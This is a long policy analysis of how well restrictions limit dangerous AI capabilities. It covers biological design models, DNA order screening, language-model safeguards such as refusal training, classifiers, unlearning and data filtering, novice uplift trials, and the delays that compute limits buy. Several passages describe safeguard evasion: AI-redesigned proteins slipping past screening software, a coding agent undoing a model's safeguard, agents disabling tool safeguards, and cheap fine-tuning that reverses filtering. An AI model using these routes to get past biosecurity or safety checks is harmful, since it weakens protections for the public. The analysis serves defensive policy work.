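Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and let anyone use a limited version through a website, but it did not publish the code. Scientists protested that they couldn't check the results or build on them. That November the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights, for non-commercial use only.

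Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy, in the same month. They had built it in four months, according to GovAI. Google DeepMind's restrictions therefore delayed public access to a model this accurate by only about half a year. The company had both commercial and safety reasons for the restrictions, but restrictions made only for safety would have had the same weakness, because others could still have trained a similar model on the public data.

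EvolutionaryScale offered the larger versions of ESM3 as hosted models and published the smallest, which it trained without viral data. Academics can study and adapt this weaker version, but customers can use the most capable one only through the company.

Stricter arrangements exist for models that few people need. An American national laboratory has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the US population. When a government agency wants a forecast, the laboratory runs the model itself and briefs the agency on the result. Nobody outside the laboratory can copy the model. But the laboratory can run it only so often because it needs a lot of computing power, and few journals will publish work based on a model that other scientists can't examine.

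### From a design to an organism

A biological design model outputs a file, and most designs need laboratory work before anyone knows whether they function. For example, ESM3's developers used it to design a new fluorescent protein and needed two rounds of laboratory tests to find a bright one.

A whole virus is harder to design, because its parts have to work together inside a living cell. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs and got 16 working viruses. These viruses are among the simplest known and do not infect people. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises part of a report by the National Academies, says current models cannot reliably design new pathogens because suitable data is lacking.

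Turning a harmful design into an organism requires DNA, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to test the result. A terrorist, unlike a state weapons programme, could not safely or easily run the hundreds of trials that an ordinary laboratory can. These physical requirements apply equally to advice from a language model, so they do not make one kind of model easier to restrict than the other.

### Screening DNA orders

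Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and those companies can check what they sell. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the usual procedure, in which software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. It can do this without knowing whether a model produced the design, or which one.

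Companies began to develop screening for synthetic DNA orders after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Screening was voluntary at first. Under the White House policy of 5 November 2026, anyone with federal funding for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The policy doesn't bind buyers without federal funding, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of biological models.

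Several leaders of DNA manufacturers have asked for a broader rule. In June 2026 they and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling on Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Few restrictions on AI models have this much support from the companies they would apply to. Manufacturers that already pay for screening presumably also want their competitors to pay for it.

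Biological models can weaken screening because they can redesign a protein so that it looks unfamiliar but may still work. In a 2025 study in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins, entirely on computers, and found that screening software could miss the new versions. The team worked with the software's makers on updates that made it less vulnerable. An international biosecurity organisation manages access to the study's sensitive data and tools and checks each applicant.

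In a later laboratory test with harmless proteins, the redesigned proteins seemed unable to keep working if they differed enough from the originals to evade the updated software. That is reassuring, but tests on harmless proteins are only indirect evidence about dangerous ones.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave four updated screening programs a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, using only short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two programs did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

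The test was somewhat favourable to the software because it used only sequences that at least three of the four programs had already caught in full. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make DNA or screening software. The main limit, which Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge, is that the programs depend on resemblance to something known. If a future model can design working proteins that resemble nothing in the databases, the programs will miss them. Researchers are developing software that predicts what a sequence does, but none of it is ready for routine use.

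Poor screening by suppliers may be a bigger problem today than cleverly designed sequences. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers sent worrying material to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Certification should help if the government tests suppliers in the same way.

### Agents that operate biological models

An agent is a language model that can run programs and carry out a task in many steps. It can operate a biological design model for someone who doesn't know how, which weakens the protection that came from biological design models being difficult to use.

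Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* Many chose a suitable biological tool about 80 per cent of the time when the question described a function, but all did worse when it described a realistic research problem. The models could also operate ESM3 and a tool that predicts how viruses escape immunity, though most made mistakes on some attempts, often in handling data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help.

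The leading hosted models often refused tasks involving viral proteins, or filters blocked the requests. This protection lasts only until an open-weight model can do the same tasks, which usually takes a few months.

Coding agents can also help people modify biological models. GovAI reports that an engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to partly undo the safeguard of a published biological model in a weekend. It judges the danger low because other public models already did better at the task, but the experiment shows that a safeguard can't rely on the programming needed to remove it being difficult. If agents become good enough to build specialised models from public data, restricting the existing ones will matter even less.

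*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns that safeguards inside a biological tool are unlikely to be enough because an agent may ignore or disable them. It recommends coordinated controls on the language model, the agent software and the tool, along with DNA screening.

Restricting agents and biological models separately can still help. A novice needs both, so withholding either can stop them. An expert can run the biological model without an agent, so only restricting the biological model helps against experts. A host that checks its users can also keep out unidentified agents. But neither restriction helps much if people can already download suitable versions of both.

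### Which models are easier to restrict

The scores below are for keeping a new model from a small group that wants to make a dangerous pathogen. The scores in the second column apply when the developer hosts the model and nobody else has similar measurements.

| Condition | Biological model trained on public data | Biological model trained on withheld measurements | Leading hosted language model |
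| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Few holders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slow copying | No | No | Partly |
| Slow rediscovery | No | Yes | Partly |
| Separability | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Visible evasion | No | Partly | Partly |
| Consent of holders | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Legal authority | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Restricting a narrow model is attractive mainly because it leaves most other work unaffected. If a developer limits access to a model of how dangerous viruses spread, nearly all biologists can work as before, and the few who need the model can apply for access. A language model serves hundreds of millions of people, mostly for unrelated purposes, so its developer can't ask each of them for a grant document. A developer also loses less revenue by restricting a virus model, because it has few paying customers.

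Dangerous capabilities are harder to separate from useful ones in a broad model like Evo 2. The National Academies argue that nobody can identify in advance which data would allow a risky prediction, so developers would have to remove large amounts of data and would hinder useful research. The ESM3 comparison suggests that excluding data can have little effect on work unrelated to viruses. It affects vaccine researchers much more, because they need the ability that the exclusions remove.

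Language model developers are more willing to restrict access to their weights than developers of biological design models, and better able to secure them. They already want to keep the weights secret and can pay people to guard them, while a university laboratory that builds a biological model gains most from giving it away. A biological model is also usually a smaller file, so it is quicker to steal.

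Restricting existing biological models does almost nothing, because people everywhere have copies of the published ones and a small team can rebuild many of the rest. The published models include more than half of the high-performing tools with high potential for misuse. DNA screening is more useful because it doesn't depend on recalling models.

Future biological design models trained on public data would be harder to restrict than a leading language model, and the example of AlphaFold 3 suggests that restricting one would delay access by months. A model that depends on new, withheld measurements of dangerous viruses would be easier to restrict. Hosting it for vetted users could keep it from small groups as long as both the weights and the measurements stay private, but a state able to repeat the experiments could build its own with enough time and money.

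## Hazardous knowledge that models can state

Unlike a biological design model, a language model can explain hazardous knowledge to a novice in plain words. Whether a restriction can keep that knowledge from a person depends largely on where else they could get it.

### Four kinds of hazardous knowledge

**Published facts** are already in journals, textbooks and patents, and nobody can withdraw them. If a model refuses to state one, the user only has to look it up.

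An **assembled plan** is a selection of the relevant facts, put in order and adapted to the user's situation. Howard Morland did this work himself for his hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*. Such a plan may not exist until someone asks for it, so refusing to write one withholds more than refusing to state a fact. But a person with enough time and training can still write it.

**Practical help** addresses a problem the user has run into, such as cells that keep dying in the laboratory. A good answer depends on what the user did, so no book contains it, and people usually get it from an experienced colleague. A long project requires such help many times, which gives the model's host many chances to notice and refuse.

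**New knowledge** is something nobody had worked out before the model did, such as a previously unknown flaw in a web browser. A developer that controls access to the model can decide who gets this knowledge first, but another model may produce it soon after.

### Five safeguards

In refusal training, the developer rewards a model for declining dangerous requests, a habit that fine-tuning can remove from downloaded weights.

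Developers of hosted models can add classifiers, which are separate programs that estimate how likely each request or answer is to be dangerous and block those above some threshold. A lower threshold stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more legitimate ones from students and doctors. Classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they can't block requests to a downloaded copy of the model.

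A developer can check users' identities and answer requests from approved users that it refuses from everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose building this restriction into the model. They add small modules to the network, each for one sensitive subject. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network. The developer can then switch the module on for an approved virologist and off for everyone else.

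They tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Switching a module off worked about as well as never training on its subject, and the method took one training run instead of the five needed to train separate models. The largest model they trained had 5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a leading model.

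A developer can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. One common method, RMU, trains the model further so that dangerous text produces scrambled internal signals while other text produces the usual ones. The knowledge tends to come back after a little fine-tuning, which suggests that these methods mostly hide it.

The remaining option is to filter the training text so that the model never learns the subject. This is the most promising safeguard for open-weight models, because the model has no hidden knowledge for a user to recover.

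People sometimes get around the safeguards on hosted models. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic reported cases involving working scientists in September 2026, without asserting that the scientists meant harm.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested training-data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text with dangerous biology removed, using 550 billion tokens for each.

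The filter had two steps. First, a simple program flagged any document containing at least two words from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on relevant subjects. This flagged about 8 per cent of the collection. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every flagged document. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

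O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons, though the questions themselves are fairly harmless. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that models could guess, and also ran a version in which the model was never shown the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

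The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

The fine-tuning still took little compute, about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual approximation, or roughly nine hours on one H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of reversing the filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text.

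O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text may be the harder part. The documents and test questions they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to prepare. The argument is good where the knowledge is scarce but weaker for published facts, since an attacker can download papers without paying experts to write questions about them.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing facts. The researchers had a Claude model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the tested models each question with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, so they could use facts they lacked once a passage supplied them. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, helped prevent this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

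This makes filtering least useful for the knowledge that is easiest to find. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if someone can find the dangerous text with a search tool. That is true of a single fact but less convincing for an assembled plan, because a novice may find 50 relevant papers without knowing how they fit together.

The experiments have other limits. The models were weak by 2025 standards, and multiple-choice questions test knowledge, which is only part of what a model would need to help someone make a weapon.

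### Newer filtering experiments

Most later experiments use medicine or general biology as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger than those tested.

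Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to undo. They removed medical documents from the training text, then used some of them in one reversed step after every 50 ordinary training steps, to make the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text a model of about 1 billion parameters had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

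| Method | Tokens needed to relearn |
| --- | --- |
| Removing documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Removing words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and training against them | 2.09 million |

The new method made the attack take 20 times as much work, but one H100 could still do it in about half a minute. The effect lasted longer on medical exam questions, where the model still did worse than one that had only been filtered when the attack ended.

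The 0.10 million tokens in the table are about 1/3,000 of the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference must come from the smaller model and the different measure of success. But Glarou and Jaggi also picked whichever fine-tuning settings worked fastest against each model, while O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. A more skilled attacker might therefore need far fewer than 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues say that stronger attacks probably exist.

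Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a network for biology and deleted that part after training. Their separate tests on children's stories in two languages suggest that text the filter has missed still mostly changes the reserved part. Their biology model, which had 254 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, needed 92 million tokens to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU. A strictly filtered model also needed 92 million, so the method was no harder to undo than filtering, but it did less damage to knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It required about 6 per cent more computing.

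Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in biological models. They trained protein models without viral proteins, then restored the lost abilities by fine-tuning on the missing sequences. The fine-tuning cost at most about $80, even for their largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the strongest defences available for open-weight models but advises against relying on it alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says filtering works for whole fields of science but not for niche scientific topics. Nobody yet knows whether filtering could remove a model's ability to attack computers without removing its ability to defend them.

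### A laboratory trial with novices

All these tests measure a model's knowledge, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could do with that knowledge. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes.

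The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

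The counts in the first row, four people and five, are too small to show much about which group did better. The difference in the second row could also be due to chance, though it is close to statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

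The models seem to have helped more with getting started than with solving problems. More people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But in the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used them ordered supplies sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a description.

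The trial was too small to detect a difference reliably, because fewer people finished the core tasks than its designers had expected. They had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also cannot show what newer models can do. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only near the end. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture to one. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people may have become better at using them. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published.

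The trial may also have made the work look easier than it is, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. It provides little evidence about how much a model would help an expert, or about safeguards, since the models ran without active safety classifiers.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic publishes a "system card" for each major model, describing the company's tests and the risks it sees. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons and whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

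| Model | Month in 2026 | Anthropic's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | April | Probably meets CB-1, does not meet CB-2 |
| Sonnet 5 | June | Limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability |
| Mythos 5 | June | Treated as meeting CB-1, judged not to meet CB-2 |
| Opus 5 | July | Treated as meeting CB-1, judged not to meet CB-2 |

In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic calls the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks the model without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have ample resources. Such attackers can check a doubtful answer in their own laboratory, which the novices in the trial often couldn't do.

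By these accounts, the leading models can offer dangerous plans and practical help, but can't yet reliably produce new knowledge about weapons. The evidence on plans is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic test in which small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In a similar Anthropic trial with Mythos Preview, no participant produced a plan that experts considered both much improved by the model and realistic enough to carry out, according to a summary of the model's system card in *CB Threat Models*. The model tended to favor complicated methods and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. Yet *RSP Evaluations*, another summary of that card, reports that the model's information could be useful even to experts.

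Anthropic is judging its own products here, and outsiders can't repeat most of the tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that the company develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. Both recommendations seem reasonable, particularly since the company finds the verdict less clear than before.

Anthropic may also be restricting knowledge by leaving some material out of training. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes that model's relative weakness in biology and hacking partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training.

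### Software flaws and the release of Claude Mythos

Nobody can make people immune to a new virus in an afternoon, but a software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. A restriction on knowledge of the flaw therefore needs to last only until then, and it can succeed even if everybody learns about the flaw a month later.

Anthropic used this idea in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's claim that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to large companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

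Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, for example, used the time to try an early version of the model and fix 271 flaws it had found. The fixes shipped in Firefox 150 the same month. That is a lot of fixes for one release, though the figure doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

Progress was slower across all software. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the flaws it had found. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A longer private period would help only if there were enough people to write, test and install the fixes.

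Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, with classifiers to restrict its use for hacking. Until then, only selected organisations could use a model of this class. Defenders face a firmer deadline from open-weight models, which trailed hosted ones at hacking by about four to seven months, according to estimates from 2026. Once someone publishes an open-weight model that can find the same flaws as a hosted one, defenders who haven't yet fixed those flaws lose their advantage.

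A fix doesn't protect people who never install it, and it can reveal the flaw to attackers, as GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on older versions of Firefox showed. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted attacks observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Giving defenders first access therefore protects organisations that update promptly much better than it protects a hospital with old equipment.

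The same approach has some use in biology, where early access to a model could help researchers develop vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders. But a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a browser update, so the restriction would have to hold for much longer.

### How hazardous knowledge meets the eight conditions

These scores are for keeping knowledge about biological weapons from a small group. The last column assumes that a capable model is already public.

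| Condition | Published facts, any model | Plan, hosted model | Practical help, hosted model | New knowledge, hosted model | Plan, help or new knowledge, open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bottleneck | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Few holders | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Slow copying | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Slow rediscovery | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
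| Separability | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Visible evasion | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Consent of holders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal authority | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The physical bottleneck is the laboratory work. Copying weakens a restriction on practical help slightly less than a restriction on a plan, because a saved answer to one person's problem may not solve the next person's. Separability is marked "partly" in the open-weight column because a developer can filter the training text before release, though users can supply the missing facts.

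Anyone with a computer can use a newly found software flaw, so there is no physical bottleneck. But a software flaw can meet the slow-rediscovery condition much more easily than biological knowledge can, because the flaw only has to stay unknown to outsiders until defenders fix it.

Refusing tailored help is therefore worthwhile for hosted models, mainly because it hinders people who have no expert to ask. It stops being effective once an open-weight model can give the same help. It matters least to a state whose weapons scientists already have the practical experience that novices would seek from the model.

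## How much time a restriction buys when other inputs improve

Restrictions on computing power weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. A short calculation can roughly estimate how long such a restriction stays effective.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose that training a model with some capability takes R times as much computing as a restricted party has. If better methods and data cut that requirement by a factor of g every year, the party catches up when the total reduction reaches R:

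delay in years = ln R ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The party's own hardware also improves. If its computing grows h-fold a year, the delay shrinks to:

delay in years = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln h)

Computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so h is about 1.3 with a constant budget. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the last decade because developers also spent more (*From AGI to ASI* (2026)). Chip controls are meant to keep the restricted party's h well below that rate.

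The table gives the delay for a party with a tenth of the computing it needs.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | No hardware growth | 1.3-fold growth | Fourfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, so stricter limits bring diminishing returns. A government that has a tenfold gap must widen it to a hundredfold to double the delay. With no hardware growth, halving a party's chips adds about eight months if g is 3, and two months if g is 60.

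The formula gives the time the restricted party needs to reach the leaders' current capability, but the leaders will have advanced by then. If the leaders' computing grows fourfold a year and the restricted party's only doubles, R doubles every year. With g at 3, the restricted party then waits nearly five months longer for each year's new capabilities than for the previous year's.

The formula also assumes that the party lacks only computing power and can use the same methods as everyone else. A party with few chips may catch up more slowly than the formula implies, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run.

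### Where the estimates of g come from

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text, then estimates how much less of each was needed in later years to reach the same error. It measures only pre-training.

Anson Ho, who led that study, also worked on the one behind the figure of 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, then fitted:

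capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing improves capability, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). The estimated values are 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb, which give a factor of about 6. But the estimate of k is based on only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. Estimating k from one generation at a time gives factors of 5, 4 and 20.

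The figures of 16 and 60 come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The study tracked the least computing that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was nearly 60-fold. The method is unstable, with results for individual scores ranging from about twofold to 30,000-fold. One critic said that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, distorted the results. Removing them lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16.

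These studies measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, while MIRI included them because it wanted to know how fast others catch up after someone shows that a capability is possible. MIRI's method also tracks whichever model appears to have used the least compute, so errors in the compute estimates tend to raise its estimated rate. MIRI's faster rates are a better guide if the restricted party can learn from the leaders' models, and the slower rates are better otherwise.

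Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this evidence, which it calls "pretty shoddy", and gives a best guess of 10. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Newer studies have not narrowed the range. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models and found that methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between roughly early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. The smallest amount of computing needed to reach a fairly low score on a broad test of knowledge fell much faster. Over about two years, it fell 50-fold among major developers (about 7-fold a year) and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included (about 90-fold a year). A single dataset can therefore support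 nearly the whole range of published estimates.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four sources and gets about 2.5. The main source measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train one.

| Source | g | Range | Delay for a tenfold gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 years (1.1 to 5.5) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years (0.6 to 5.7) |
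| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 | Not given | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years (0.6 to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1 year (0.6 to 3.3) |
| MIRI, overall view | 20 | 2 to 200 | 0.8 years (0.4 to 3.3) |

The delay estimates exclude hardware growth, and their ranges are not strictly comparable because some are 80 per cent intervals and others are 95 per cent.

### A test on Chinese models

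In October 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest published estimate for a non-Chinese model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Under the formula, China would need 2.9 years to close this 25-fold gap without hardware growth if g is 3, and more than nine months even if g is 60. Yet the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best hosted ones by only about three to eight months.

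The discrepancy remains after accounting for hardware growth. If computing power grows fourfold a year and g is 3, the predicted lag falls to 1.3 years, but a six-month lag would still require g to be above 150.

The gap may be overstated because it is measured against Grok 4, which used an unusual amount of computing for its ability. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed similarly and used around a fifth as much. Measured against GPT-5, the gap is only fivefold, and the formula with fourfold hardware growth gives a lag of about eight months if g is 3 and six months if g is 6. That would match the measured lag without any special explanation. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and leading American developers rarely disclose how much computing they use. If their 2026 models used far more, the formula would again predict a longer lag than the one measured.

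Distillation could also explain a lot, because estimates of a model's training computing normally leave out the computing used to train its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training computing. A saving that large would close a 25-fold gap by itself. But DistilBERT's developers had the teacher's weights, while a Chinese developer that distils Claude has only Claude's answers.

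Published research helps Chinese developers, but it doesn't by itself reduce the gap, because the leaders can read the same papers. Chinese developers would have to use their computing better than the leaders do, and there is little evidence that they do. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft was 60 times as efficient, though their data end in March 2025. They also attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to computing, which makes it less likely that better methods alone offset a 25-fold disadvantage in computing.

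Rented and smuggled chips help explain how Chinese developers could train large models at all. They don't explain why 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was enough, if that figure was calculated from a model's size and the amount of training text, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the chips are. These chips would matter more if developers used them for experiments, generating data or post-training, which such estimates mostly omit.

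Nobody has the data to tell these explanations apart, and several may be true at once. The test is a good reason not to count on the 2.9 years, though it can't establish a value for g.

### Which artifacts can replace which

Computing can replace data, as when the K2 Team used models to write much of its training text. Producing a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it with a model of the same size. If a model as large as K2-Horizon wrote all 10 trillion tokens, it would use about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth of the computing used to pre-train K2-Horizon. Anyone who downloads the text benefits from that computing without needing the chips.

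Better data can also substitute for computing power, because a model learns more from each token of well-chosen text. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and notes that the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion. If Epoch is right, keeping algorithms secret would not reduce much of g.

Developers can partly make up for less computing during training by using more when the model answers, as they already do with reasoning models. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that if such models became dangerous enough, governments might have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

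A group that can download a model's weights doesn't need the hardware, data or insights to train it. If g is 3 and its hardware doesn't improve, a group with a thousandth of the computing it needs would wait more than six years to train a model itself. It would wait only six months if someone published an equivalent model by then. The delay depends on the fastest open route, so tightening restrictions on slower routes doesn't lengthen it.

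AI systems may also replace researchers, which would raise g. In Tadepalli's model, this could make progress accelerate indefinitely with a fixed number of chips and people if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and the computing needed for each task falls quickly enough. The second condition is met by the smaller margin. On the central estimates, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything above 2 is enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, which are likely to be a serious bottleneck, according to the Epoch AI article.

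Even a modest speed-up would let a restricted party reach today's capabilities sooner. But it might not help that party catch up with the leaders, who have more chips and so can run more AI systems as researchers.

### Whether a lasting halt must cover everything

Scher argues that a durable halt to AI development would have to cover computing, algorithms and data, because progress in one can cancel limits on another. The formula supports this, because any fixed limit on computing eventually fails as long as g stays above 1.

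Grok 4, for example, used about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's proposed treaty would allow. If nothing restrained research, a model of the same ability would fit under the limit after 5.7 years at g = 3, or 1.5 years at g = 60.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than "a few months". That could be right for a capability that needs twice the compute limit, because it would fit under the limit in two to eight months. It looks too pessimistic for a capability that needs 500 times the limit. Nobody knows in advance how far above the limit a dangerous capability will be.

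The highest estimates of g probably overstate how soon a halt would fail, because they measure how quickly developers catch up with existing models. During a worldwide halt, developers couldn't catch up by distilling a more advanced model, because nobody would have trained one. Limits on research would lower g further. If they cut ln g to a tenth, every delay would become ten times as long. But cutting the number of researchers to a tenth would probably lengthen delays by less than that, since researchers often duplicate one another's work.

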